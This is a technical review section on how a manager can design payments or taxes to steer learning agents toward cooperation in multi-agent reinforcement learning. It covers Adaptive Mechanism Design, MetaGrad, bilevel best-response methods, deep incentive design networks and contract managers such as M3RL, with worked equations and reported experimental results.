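*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) addressed the credit problem two years before the AI Economist. Its manager can reward or punish each player after seeing everyone's actions. In principle, it could always remove the conflict by paying each player the sum of the others' rewards. Learning what to pay is hard because the total raw reward $W$ depends on the players' policies and not directly on the payments.

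Their solution is to have the manager predict how each player is about to learn. It assumes that player $i$ will take one step uphill on its own total reward:

$$\Delta\theta^i = \beta\, \nabla_{\theta^i}\bigl(V^i + \hat V^i\bigr),$$

where $V^i$ is the player's expected raw reward, $\hat V^i$ is its expected payment and $\beta$ is its learning rate. The manager then tries to maximise welfare after that step, which for small steps is

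$$W(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx W(\theta) + \sum_i (\Delta\theta^i)^\top \nabla_{\theta^i} W(\theta).$$

Only the payment part of $\Delta\theta^i$ depends on the manager's parameters $\eta$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\eta W(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx \beta \sum_i \bigl(\nabla_\eta \nabla_{\theta^i} \hat V^i\bigr)^\top \nabla_{\theta^i} W(\theta).$$

The manager raises a payment if it would push a player's policy in a direction that increases welfare.

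In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose each player has one parameter $\theta$ and cooperates with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. Cooperating is always worth 1 less than defecting, so with a payment of $\eta$ the player's update is $\beta\,p(1-p)(\eta - 1)$. Raising $\eta$ by one unit adds $\beta\,p(1-p)$ to $\theta$, and each unit of $\theta$ adds $2p(1-p)$ to welfare. For two players that both cooperate with probability $p$, the gradient is therefore

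$$4\beta\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^2,$$

or about $0.14\beta$ when $p$ is a quarter. It is positive, so the manager learns to pay for cooperation. The corresponding term in simultaneous training was zero.

The gradient of the benefit is also very small. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Baumann and colleagues use, it is 0.0014, whereas the full cost of the payment has a gradient of 0.5. The method counts only the benefit from a single update, although the change in behaviour may last for thousands of episodes. A manager that counted the full cost would never start paying. Baumann and colleagues weight the cost by only 0.0002, so the benefit outweighs it at first. As cooperation becomes common, $p(1-p)$ shrinks, and in this simplified version the cost outweighs the benefit once the players cooperate about 90% of the time.

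The manager in the experiments did something similar. It began by rewarding cooperation. Once the players cooperated nearly all the time, it stopped the rewards and relied on punishing defection, which it rarely had to do.

Baumann and colleagues tried the method on three two-player games. In Chicken, a player gets 3.5 for exploiting a cooperator, instead of 3 for cooperating too, but does worse if both defect than if it is exploited. In Stag Hunt, each player does best when both cooperate, but a player that cooperates alone gets nothing. The table shows how often both players cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

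| Game | No manager | After 4,000 episodes with the manager | After 4,000 more without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in Stag Hunt, so the manager only has to steer the players to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the manager has to remain in place even when it is paying out almost nothing, because the threat of punishment keeps the players cooperating.

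These results rely on exact formulas for each player's expected reward. When the manager had to estimate the gradients from the players' actual moves, cooperation fell to 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in Chicken, and the average payment per round in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31. This is a serious weakness, since exact formulas are rarely available in larger games. Adding players was less of a problem, as players in a ten-player prisoner's dilemma again learned to cooperate with high probability.

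Baumann and colleagues also tested a manager that could only move rewards between the players. Cooperation stayed at 99% in Chicken but dropped to 91% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69% in Stag Hunt, where the results varied widely between runs. In Stag Hunt the manager needs to make mutual cooperation more attractive to both players at once, or mutual defection less attractive to both, and it can't do either by taking rewards from one player and giving them to the other.

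### Waiting for the update

In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method Yang and colleagues published in 2020, the agents reward one another. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which sets the rewards it gives the others based on what they do. The agent adjusts this function to increase its own raw reward, minus a penalty for the rewards it gives out.

A LIO agent gives the other agents rewards, lets them update, and measures its own performance in the next episode, instead of predicting how they will learn. Yang and colleagues found that this worked better than a version that did not wait for the updates. They also proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

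The 2022 paper gives the same procedure to a single central manager and calls it MetaGrad. A meta-gradient is a gradient that passes through another learner's update. Training runs as follows:

1. The agents play an episode $\tau$ with their current policies $\theta$, under incentive rule $\eta$.
2. Each agent updates its policy from $\theta^i$ to $\hat\theta^i$ using its rewards and incentives in $\tau$.
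3. The agents play a new episode $\hat\tau$ with the updated policies.
4. The manager adjusts $\eta$ according to how well the group did in $\hat\tau$.
5. The agents use $\hat\tau$ for their next update, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The method uses each new episode both to judge the previous incentives and to train the agents, so it needs no more episodes than simultaneous training.

The manager's adjustment in step 4 comes from the chain rule. If $W$ is the agents' total raw reward in the new episode and $\psi$ is the cost of the incentives, the gradient is

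$$\nabla_\eta J^M = \sum_i \bigl(\nabla_\eta \hat\theta^i\bigr)^\top \nabla_{\hat\theta^i} W \;-\; \nabla_\eta \psi.$$

The term $\nabla_\eta \hat\theta^i$ describes how agent $i$'s updated policy would have differed if the incentives had been slightly different. To find it, start from a standard policy-gradient update,

$$\hat\theta^i = \theta^i + \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid o^i_t)\; G^i_t(\eta),$$

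where $o^i_t$ is what the agent observed and $G^i_t(\eta)$ is everything it earned from step $t$ onwards, including incentives. Only $G^i_t$ depends on $\eta$. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\eta \hat\theta^i = \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid o^i_t)\, \bigl(\nabla_\eta G^i_t\bigr)^\top.$$

The manager can calculate $\nabla_\eta G^i_t$ because it set the incentives. It estimates $\nabla_{\hat\theta^i} W$, the effect of agent $i$'s policy on welfare, from the new episode, as any policy-gradient learner would.

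Suppose the manager in Escape Room paid an agent 0.8 for pulling the lever in the first episode. A higher payment would have made the agent's updated policy more likely to pull. If pulling lets another agent leave with +10 in the new episode, more pulling increases welfare. Both effects are positive, so the manager raises the payment. It can do this before the agent's behaviour has changed much, as long as the agent still pulls the lever sometimes.

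The manager waits for the agents to make only one learning update before it adjusts their incentives again. Waiting until they settled on a best response would measure the incentives' effect more accurately, but it would require a full training run for every small adjustment. Yang and colleagues also doubt that waiting would help, since the best response to incentives that are about to change isn't obviously a better guide.

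A manager that judges payments by a single update again faces the problem of comparing a small, immediate benefit with the full cost. This is probably why Yang and colleagues used a separate optimiser for the cost in Escape Room, with its own learning rate, which they chose by searching for settings that performed well. In both methods, then, the balance between welfare and spending depends partly on tuning, not only on the manager's stated objective.

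### What the manager needs to know about the agents

To use the formula for $\nabla_\eta \hat\theta^i$, the manager must know each agent's policy parameters and how the agent updates them. The agents must learn by following gradients, and their rewards must change smoothly with the incentives, as they do with simple payments and bracketed taxes. Yang and colleagues also describe a variant for agents that learn the value of each action instead of learning a policy directly.

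A developer who trains all the agents can supply this information, but a company is unlikely to let an outside manager look inside its agents. Yang and colleagues suggest that the manager instead simulate the update on a surrogate for each agent, a model that learns to imitate the agent's observed choices. The 2020 paper tests a version of this for agents that reward each other. That version still requires the agents to observe or estimate each other's observations, actions and rewards, and to know that they all learn by reinforcement.

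The main experiments in the 2022 paper gave the manager direct access instead. Baumann and colleagues likewise propose fitting a model to each player's moves, but leave it for future work. Such a model can capture how an agent behaves now, but not how quickly it learns or by what rule. The manager has to assume both, and a wrong assumption could make it overestimate or underestimate the effect of a payment.

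### Escape Room and Cleanup

Yang and colleagues compared MetaGrad with simultaneous training in eight runs of Escape Room. After payments, MetaGrad scored about 26 with five agents and two lever-pullers, and about 40 with ten agents and five lever-pullers. Both scores are close to the best possible under the formula given earlier. In the two-agent game, the manager ended up paying slightly more than 1 to the agent that pulled the lever and nothing to the one that left.

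Simultaneous training did not reliably solve the game, whether the manager chose from a short list of payments or from the whole range between 0 and 2. Only one of its eight runs succeeded, and that run used the same random seed as the search for good training settings. This supports the view that such a manager learns by luck. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the failures, because Yang and colleagues tuned every method equally hard, starting from 128 combinations of settings for each.

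They also tried Baumann and colleagues' method on the two-agent game. It learned more slowly than MetaGrad and became numerically unstable, so they stopped the runs after 6,000 episodes. The earlier drop in performance with estimated gradients had suggested the same weakness.

Yang and colleagues use a version of Cleanup with two agents on a 7 × 7 map. The agents always face the same way, so an agent has to walk to the river to clear waste instead of firing its cleaning beam from among the apples. This makes the dilemma harsher. The researchers also removed a second beam, which agents in the original game can fire at each other.

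Over ten runs, MetaGrad reached high welfare by rewarding one agent for cleaning while the other collected apples. Under simultaneous training, agents sometimes cleaned but then immediately competed for the apples that appeared, and welfare stayed low. Yang and colleagues also trained a single policy to control both agents, as a rough upper limit on welfare. They show these results in graphs and don't give the scores in the text.

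A later method, *IQ-Flow*, was also tested on the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, but in repeated form. The paper tracks how the incentives change the games' payoffs over 750 episodes of training. By the end, an agent earns more by cooperating than by defecting, whether the other agent cooperates or defects. This is true both for a single round and for estimated future rewards. Baumann and colleagues' manager achieved the same result in the prisoner's dilemma. Checking the payoffs is useful because high scores alone can't show that cooperating is the better choice. A group of agents might score well simply because none of them has yet discovered that defecting earns more.

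### A smaller gap in the taxed economy

In Gather-Trade-Build, Yang and colleagues used a 15 × 15 map and much shorter episodes of 100 steps, divided into ten tax periods. They ran each method four times. Without staged training, MetaGrad achieved higher welfare than both simultaneous training and the US tax. Its taxes left incomes less equal than the US tax did, but agents traded and built more, and even the less skilled agents had higher incomes.

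With staged training, MetaGrad again beat simultaneous training. It also beat the US tax, except in one run where welfare suddenly dropped after about 150,000 episodes. Simultaneous training never overtook the US tax in the long run, which contradicts Zheng and colleagues' results. Yang and colleagues suggest that introducing taxes partway through may have done more harm than good, because the extra settings are hard to tune.

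The length of training may matter too. Yang and colleagues report results after 20 million steps (200,000 episodes of 100 steps). Zheng and colleagues' original study used 1 billion, and their manager began to improve only after about 30 million. The two economies differ in size, so the step counts are not directly comparable, but the shorter training makes Yang and colleagues' results weak evidence that the AI Economist would lose to MetaGrad at full scale. Four runs are also too few to show how often MetaGrad's sudden drop would recur.

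Even so, simultaneous training did much better here than in the other two games. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the manager receives. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build can earn money under almost any tax, so the manager's score always reflects what they are doing, even if the effect of a tax shows up an episode late. If a payment in Escape Room is below 1, nobody pulls the lever, nobody leaves, and the manager gets no sign that a slightly larger payment would have worked. Cleanup has a similar threshold, because the payment must make up for the apples an agent misses while cleaning.

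Another possible explanation is what the agents can observe. In Gather-Trade-Build they see the tax rates and can learn to respond to them within an episode. In Escape Room they see only where everyone is standing, so a payment can affect behaviour only through learning, which is the case that simultaneous training handles worst. Yang and colleagues don't separate the two explanations, but one way to do so would be to hide the tax rates from the agents.

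Both explanations may account for why simultaneous training was enough in the supply chain. The factories earned about 0.5 per step even without a manager, so the manager always had a score that varied with their orders. The factories also observed each week's subsidy rates before ordering, so once they had learned to respond to the rates, the manager could observe a subsidy's effect within the same 52-week episode.

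The prisoner's dilemma calculation may also explain why the supply-chain manager cut its incentives so quickly, since a payment's cost affects a manager's score before its benefit does. Akatsuka and colleagues conclude that simple reinforcement learning can train a manager. But a threshold game like theirs, where good results can persist after such cuts, is an easier test than Escape Room.

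## Computing incentives from the agents' best responses

A meta-gradient predicts how a payment will change an agent's next learning update. A manager could instead work out where the agents' learning will end, and choose the payments with the best end point. To do this it has to solve the bilevel problem directly. Let $x$ stand for all the payments on offer, $\pi$ for the agents' policies taken together, and $C(x)$ for the cost of the payments. The manager wants a high value of

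$$F(x, \pi) = V^M(\pi) - w\,C(x),$$

where $V^M$ is the worth of the agents' behaviour to the manager and $w$ is the weight it puts on cost. It chooses only $x$. The policies must satisfy

$$\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}; x) \quad \text{for every agent } i,$$

so each agent's policy is a best response, payments included. Write $B(x)$ for the set of joint policies that pass this test, which are the Nash equilibria of the game that the payments create.

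### When an agent is indifferent

The set $B(x)$ may contain several joint policies that the manager values very differently. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) gives an example with two agents that each have a favourite goal. The manager wants each agent to go to the other's goal, and gains 5 if one does and 6 if both do. Agent 1 needs a payment of 1 to make up for missing its own goal, and agent 2 needs 2.

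If the manager pays agent 1 exactly 1, the agent is indifferent. If it goes where the manager wants, the manager nets 4. If it doesn't, and the manager has committed the money anyway, the manager nets −1. There are two standard ways to handle this:

$$\text{strong:}\ \max_x \max_{\pi \in B(x)} F(x, \pi), \qquad \text{weak:}\ \max_x \min_{\pi \in B(x)} F(x, \pi).$$

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent agent chooses the action that is best for the manager, while in a weak one it chooses the worst. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) describes intermediate versions, in which an indifferent agent cooperates with some probability $p$. In the example, a payment of 1 would then be worth $5p - 1$ to the manager on average.

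Under the weak assumption, the manager can pay 1.01 and net 3.99, or 1.001 and net 3.999. It can always do slightly better by paying slightly less, so no payment is best. This helps explain why, as *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes, the weak problem needs stronger assumptions to guarantee a solution. The weak problem is also harder to solve, because for every set of payments the manager must search for the response that hurts it most. Most researchers assume the strong version.

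That assumption is often harmless. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites a theorem by von Stengel and Zamir showing that, in most games a payoff table can describe, a leader can get as close as it likes to the strong value even if ties go against it. In the example, the difference costs the manager a cent. But a small bonus breaks a tie only if the manager can pay for one action and not the other. It also may not be enough when agents affect one another. In the prisoner's dilemma where the manager promised money only for mutual cooperation, mutual defection was also an equilibrium, and the manager needed a second promise to remove it.

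### Turning best responses into a constraint

Wei and colleagues adopt the strong assumption and let the manager choose a plan as well as payments. The plan is a policy $\pi_i$ for each agent, and the manager may use it only if the agent would be willing to follow it. With $V_i^*(x_i)$ for the most that agent $i$ could earn under payments $x_i$, the condition is

$$q(x, \pi) = \sum_i \bigl[\, V_i(\pi_i; x_i) - V_i^*(x_i) \,\bigr] \ge 0.$$

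No plan earns an agent more than its best response does, so $q$ is never positive. It is zero only when every agent's plan is a best response. The problem now has one level, and the manager can search for payments and plans together.

The search needs to know how $q$ changes with each payment. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that an agent following policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Raising the payment for that action by one unit raises the agent's total by $d^{\pi}(s,a)$, so

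$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x_i(s,a)} = d^{\pi_i}(s,a) - d^{\pi_i^*}(s,a),$$

where $\pi_i^*$ is the agent's actual best response. Suppose the plan takes the agent to some state 0.9 times per episode, but its best response goes there only 0.2 times. One more unit of payment there makes the plan 0.7 more attractive relative to the best response.

Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute each agent's best response to the current payments, and compare its visits with the plan's.
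2. Raise payments where the plan's extra visits justify the cost, and lower them elsewhere.
3. Adjust the plan towards what is better for the manager and more acceptable to the agents.

The algorithm recalculates every round how much weight to give the constraint relative to the manager's objective. Wei and colleagues prove that the search converges to a stationary point, where no small change in payments or plans helps. To compute the best responses, the manager must know each agent's rewards and how that agent's actions change its state.

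Their agents also don't affect one another's states or rewards, and are linked only through the manager's objective. The method therefore doesn't apply to a social dilemma such as Escape Room, where an agent's best response depends on what the others do.

### Where a local search stalls

The two-agent example has four stationary points:

| Payment to agent 1 | Payment to agent 2 | Manager's net gain |
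| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

The best choice is to pay only agent 1, because adding agent 2 raises the manager's gain from 5 to 6 but costs 2. A search that starts with no payments never reaches this choice. Raising a payment from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.1 and changes nobody's behaviour, so the search stays at 0. A search that reaches the last row also gets stuck, because even a small cut to agent 2's payment loses its cooperation, and the saving outweighs that loss only after a much larger cut.

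Making the agents' choices partly random smooths out these jumps, but it may not help much. In a version that Wei and colleagues also study, agent 1 goes to its own goal with probability

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{20(x_1 - 1)}}.$$

If the manager pays agent 2 nothing, it nets about $5 - 5p_1 - x_1$. Raising $x_1$ slightly from 0 brings in about 0.0000002 per unit spent. By this formula, a gradient search that starts with $x_1$ below about 0.77 returns to zero, while one that starts above 0.77 settles at about 1.23, where the manager nets about 3.7.

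A meta-gradient has an advantage here because a single learning update can shift an agent's policy slightly even when the payment is below the threshold.

Wei and colleagues found the same problem in a 6 × 6 gridworld. Two robots can each end at a goal worth 10 or one worth 8, and fires along the way carry a penalty of 5. The manager gains 10 if both robots choose the goals worth 8, and each unit it pays counts as a cost of 0.1. All three runs started with a payment of 2 to each robot but with different starting plans.

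| Starting plan | Final payments | Manager's objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each robot's best response to the starting payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| The plan that is best for the manager | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| Robot 1 likely to go where the manager wants, robot 2 unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

The algorithm gave the worst result when its starting plan was what the robots would actually do. The difference in visits between the plan and the robots' best response is then zero, so at first only the cost affects the payments, and it pushes them down. Starting from the manager's ideal plan instead makes the algorithm search for payments that would support that plan. Because this runs in simulation, a manager can try many starting plans and keep the best result, though doing so takes more computing time.

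### Agents that choose partly at random

Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, remove ties by assuming that agents value some randomness for its own sake. Each agent maximises its reward plus $\tau$ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. It then has exactly one best response:

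$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\tau},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's expected total after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This policy changes smoothly with the payments. If the manager changes only rewards, the formulas of Thoma and colleagues give

$$\frac{\partial \pi^*(a \mid s)}{\partial x} = \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\tau} \left[ \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial x} - \sum_{a'} \pi^*(a' \mid s)\, \frac{\partial Q(s,a')}{\partial x} \right].$$

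For a single payment $x$, $\partial Q(s,a)/\partial x$ is the discounted number of times the agent expects to collect it after taking action $a$. Raising the payment therefore makes an action more likely if the agent expects to collect the payment more often after that action than, on average, after its other options.

The manager can estimate these numbers by watching what the agents do. It doesn't need to know how they learned, only that their policies are close to the best response. The "context" in the title is anything else that varies, such as the weather or which of several agents the manager is dealing with. The manager chooses one set of incentives to do well on average across contexts. As in the work of Wei and colleagues, the agents don't play a game with one another.

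Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, list this method among those that need the agent's true reward function, and point out that the manager must be able to observe the agent repeatedly from the same states. The need for the reward function appears to come from the part of the gradient that covers changes to the environment itself. That part disappears if the manager only pays the agent, but the manager would still need to know $\tau$ and the agent's discount factor.

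Thoma and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four rooms. An agent heads for one of two goals, chosen at random, and the manager can place penalties around the map to steer it through a marked cell on the way. For one goal, the shortest route goes through the room with the marked cell, so small penalties are enough. For the other, the manager has to block the shortest route completely.

Thoma and colleagues compared their method with an exact gradient calculation, which needs full access to the agent's problem, and with a search that uses only the manager's own score. In the setting they highlight, their method scored 0.91 and the others scored 0.58 and 0.59. The two alternatives used only 38% and 26% of the available penalties, which was enough for the easy goal but not the hard one. This is another case of a local search stalling because small incentives achieve nothing. Thoma and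 colleagues suggest that random errors in their gradient estimates helped their method get past this point.

Their full results are more mixed. They tested nine combinations of settings, with ten runs each. Their method did far better than the exact gradient in two combinations and about as well in two others. The exact gradient did better in the remaining five, by at most 0.12. Random errors may sometimes help a search that would otherwise fail, but a manager can't rely on them to do so.

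In a second test, the manager set income tax and a separate sales tax on each of three goods, for two groups of households with different tastes. The method raised social welfare by about 25%. The search that used only the score reached similar welfare more slowly and didn't learn to tax the goods differently.

### A network that designs incentives

The methods described so far solve one problem at a time. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris train a neural network to produce incentives for a whole family of games, in which the agents do affect one another.

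One of their examples is a father who wants his two children to put up a Christmas tree. If both help, the tree goes up. If only one helps, it is equally likely to go up or burn down. If neither helps, there is no tree. The father sees the result but not who helped, so he can only promise each child money based on the outcome. Suppose helping costs a child $c$. Whatever the other child does, helping raises the chance of a standing tree by 50 percentage points, so the father must promise each child at least $2c$ for a standing tree.

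For contract problems like this, the network takes in three tables: what each combination of actions costs each agent, how likely each combination is to produce each outcome, and what each outcome is worth to the principal. It puts out a payment to each agent for each outcome. Training then works as follows:

1. The payments and costs together define a new game.
2. A second network, trained in advance, predicts the equilibrium of that game.
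3. The predicted equilibrium determines the principal's score.
4. The gradient of the score passes back through the second network, whose weights stay fixed, and adjusts the weights of the first.

If $\theta$ are the first network's weights, $G$ the payoffs of the new game, $\sigma$ the equilibrium and $L$ the quantity that training minimises, step 4 uses the chain rule:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma}\,\frac{d\sigma}{dG}\,\frac{dG}{d\theta}.$$

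The middle factor, $d\sigma/dG$, causes the most trouble because a game can have several separate Nash equilibria, and a small change in payoffs can make one of them vanish. The researchers therefore use correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by disobeying. For example, in Escape Room with a payment of 1.1 for pulling the lever, one such equilibrium is to toss a coin to decide which agent pulls it. They also test coarse correlated equilibria, in which each agent must decide whether to obey before seeing its recommendation.

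Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. If agents are allowed to gain a small amount by disobeying (here, up to 0.01), there is a single most random equilibrium, and it changes continuously with the payoffs. The second network predicts this equilibrium. The principal would usually prefer a different one, so this choice is more cautious than the strong Stackelberg assumption, but it is still a guess about which equilibrium the agents will reach.

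The tests covered two-player games with 2 to 16 actions each. Besides contracts, the networks designed games whose equilibrium should match a given target, and set taxes that should stop two players from overloading the same machine. The three researchers scored each result twice, once with the second network's prediction and once with an exact solver. For correlated equilibria, the averages were:

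| Problem | Measure | Predicted equilibrium | Exact equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts | Gain for the principal | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Matching a target | Distance from the target (0.40 for a uniform guess) | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| Machine scheduling | Reduction in the time to finish all jobs | 0.34 | 0.10 |

With the exact solver, 48% of the contracts left the principal worse off than offering nothing. The results for coarse correlated equilibria held up better in two of the three problems, where the principal's gain fell only from 0.33 to 0.20. The gain probably drops because training favours any payments that score well under the second network, even when that network's predictions are wrong. The researchers suggest continuing to train the second network on the games that the first one produces.

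The first network may be more useful as a source of good starting points, which the search in the gridworld lacked. Refining each contract with a local search that used the exact solver raised the principal's average gain from 0.05 to 0.29, and only 7% of the contracts still did harm.

The method is also limited to small, one-shot games. Its computation grows with the number of joint actions. If each player has 16 actions, two players have 256 joint actions and five players have over a million.

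### Searching without a gradient

*Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) treats the agents' learning as a black box, so it needs no gradients of their responses. The manager proposes a set of payments, trains simulated agents under them until their behaviour settles, and records its own score. Bayesian optimisation then fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and proposes the payments with the greatest expected improvement. Molina Concha and colleagues chose their Cleanup contracts in a similar way. This kind of search can skip past payments too small to have any effect, but each trial requires a full training run, so the payment rule must have few parameters.

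The method is for potential games, in which one function $\Phi$ tracks every agent's incentive to change. Whenever one agent changes its policy, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own total reward:

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

Agents that each pursue their own reward therefore push $\Phi$ upwards, which makes it likely that their learning will settle, though it may settle on a bad outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, each switch to defection raises the player's reward by 1, so $\Phi$ is highest when both defect. The manager's task is to reshape $\Phi$ so that it peaks at a better outcome.

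A potential game remains one if the manager adds the same function to every agent's reward, which is the case Mguni and colleagues prove. They claim this holds for any payments, but payments tailored to each agent can turn one game into any other, including one in which learning never settles.

Their first test is Braess's paradox, in which selfish drivers all take the same middle road and congest it. The manager learned to charge a toll there that spread the traffic evenly. They then used a simplified map of part of London with 8 junctions and 13 roads. After 150 trials, the manager found three roads to toll, and the drivers' total welfare rose substantially. Each trial took 6,000 learning iterations, for a total of about 900,000. In another experiment, payments moved 2,000 agents into almost exactly the spatial pattern the manager wanted. This was feasible because the simulation represents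 the crowd by its density at each place.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the manager needs | Work for each change in payments | Which response it assumes | Do agents affect one another? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues | Each agent's full decision problem | Compute every best response | The one best for the manager | No |
| Thoma and colleagues | Observed behaviour of agents near their best response | Let the agents relearn, then observe them | The only one, given some randomness | No |
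| *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* | The costs or payoffs of every joint action | One pass through the networks | The most random correlated equilibrium | Yes, in one-shot games |
| Mguni and colleagues | A simulator and the agents' goals | A full training run | Whichever one the simulated agents reach | Yes, in potential games |

None of these methods has been shown to handle agents that interact over many steps in an arbitrary game, as they do in Cleanup and the simulated economy. The two that scale best to long tasks do so by assuming that the agents don't interact.

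They also depend on the agents reaching a best response before the incentives change again. This may be reasonable for a road toll that stays the same for a year, but it is less reasonable when the manager adjusts payments every few episodes, which is partly why Yang and colleagues chose to look only one update ahead. A wrong guess about which equilibrium the agents will reach is harder to detect, because the payments will look right in simulation and fail only when real agents reach a different one.

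## Managing agents whose preferences or learning rules are unknown

To compute payments from agents' best responses, a manager needs to know their rewards, have a simulator, or observe their settled behaviour for a long time. It may have none of these if someone else built the agents. Suppose the manager offers an agent in Escape Room a payment of 1.1 to pull the lever, and the agent stays put. The agent may dislike pulling more than the manager assumed, it may be unable to pull, or it may not yet have learned that pulling earns the payment. The manager can only tell these explanations apart by making a different offer and watching how the agent responds.

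The manager has to use payments to learn about the agents as well as to steer them, and these goals can conflict. An agent that accepts 2 for a pull might have accepted 1.1, but to find out, the manager must offer less and risk losing the pull. If it never takes that risk, it may overpay forever, but if it keeps experimenting, it keeps paying for behaviour it doesn't need.

### Offering contracts to unfamiliar workers

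Shu and Tian (2018), in *M3RL*, trained a manager to run teams of agents, called workers, whose skills and preferences it doesn't know. The manager offers each worker $i$ a contract, which consists of a goal $g_i$ and a bonus $b_i$ for reaching it. The worker gets a utility $u_{ig}$ of its own from reaching goal $g$, and pursues whichever goal has the highest value of

$$u_{ig} + \mathbb{1}(g = g_i)\, b_i,$$

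where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This rule ignores whether the worker is able to reach the goal. A worker may therefore sign a contract and never deliver, so its signature tells the manager little about its skill.

The manager pays only for results. If goal $g$ is worth $v_g$ to it, its reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_i \sum_g \mathbb{1}(\text{worker } i \text{ reaches } g)\; \mathbb{1}(g = g_i)\,(v_g - b_i).$$

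In Resource Collection, the first of two test environments, workers collect four types of resource from a map that holds ten items. Each item collected under contract is worth 3 to the manager, which can offer a bonus of 1 or 2. A worker values its preferred type at 1 and the other types at 0. The manager can therefore get a worker's preferred type for a bonus of 1 and net 2. A bonus of 1 for any other type only matches what the worker would get from its preferred type, so the manager has to offer 2 to be sure the worker will collect it, and nets 1, which means that knowing each worker's preference can double the manager's profit on an item.

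The second environment, Crafting, is harder because the manager has to spend money before it earns any. Workers collect raw materials, craft them into intermediate items, and craft those into finished items. Only finished items have value to the manager (10 each), and each episode has enough materials for one or two. Every worker prefers to collect one particular material and can craft only one type of item.

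For each worker and each combination of goal and bonus, the manager estimates the chance that the worker reaches the goal within a given number of steps after signing a contract. The estimates start at zero. When a signed contract ends, the manager moves the matching estimate a tenth of the way towards 1 if the worker succeeded, or towards 0 if it failed. Three successes in a row bring an estimate to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27. Older results count for less over time, so the manager can track a worker whose skills change.

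This record can't show a worker's current goal, so the manager infers it with a recurrent network, a neural network with a memory, which takes in the worker's states, actions and contracts so far in the episode. Shu and Tian call this network a mind tracker, where "mind" means a worker's preferences, intentions and skills. They train it partly by making it predict the worker's next action, which is hard without some information about the worker's goal.

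The manager learns what to offer by actor-critic training. One part of its network, the actor, chooses the contracts, and another part, the critic, estimates the reward still to come. Training makes a contract more likely if the actual reward turns out higher than the critic's estimate. The critic makes separate estimates of how often the workers will reach each goal, $\Phi_g$, and how often the manager will pay each bonus, $\Phi_b$, and combines them:

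$$V = \sum_g v_g\, \Phi_g - \sum_b b\, \Phi_b.$$

Separate estimates help in Crafting, where the critic can learn how contracts lead to raw materials long before a finished item brings any reward.

Early in training, the manager in Crafting could lose money on every contract and learn to stop hiring. The same problem drives payments to zero in simultaneous training. Shu and Tian avoid this with a warm-up phase in which the manager learns as if its payments cost nothing, which they describe as giving the manager a loan.

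The manager also needs to test workers on jobs it would not otherwise give them. Shu and Tian give each worker a 10% chance of receiving a random goal at the start of an episode, and the worker keeps that goal until the episode ends. If the manager instead explored by taking a random action at some steps, as reinforcement learning agents usually do, it would keep cancelling contracts before the workers had time to finish.

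### What the contract manager could handle

The researchers trained the manager on a population of 40 workers and drew a new team for each episode, using four workers per team in Resource Collection and eight in Crafting. They ran every experiment five times. In every setting, the full method learned best, and its final reward was close to that of a manager that was given each worker's true skills and preferences.

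Removing parts of the method hurt performance most in Crafting. Without the separate estimates of goals and bonuses, or without the training to predict actions, the manager had almost nothing to learn from. Replacing the performance record with a summary of each worker's last 20 episodes made learning extremely slow in Resource Collection and stopped it in Crafting. A worker's past behaviour depends on the contracts it received, so a few recent episodes are probably little guide to what it would do under other contracts.

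The manager's exploration method mattered most when teams changed. In one test, new workers replaced 75% of the team every 2,000 episodes. The manager that assigned random goals for whole episodes adapted quickly, while the one that explored at random steps never reached a comparable reward. With a fixed team, the two had performed about equally well. The full method also coped when up to 20% of the workers' actions were random. Its performance fell most in unfamiliar maps when workers' preferences changed every episode, because the manager could no longer infer those preferences from the record.

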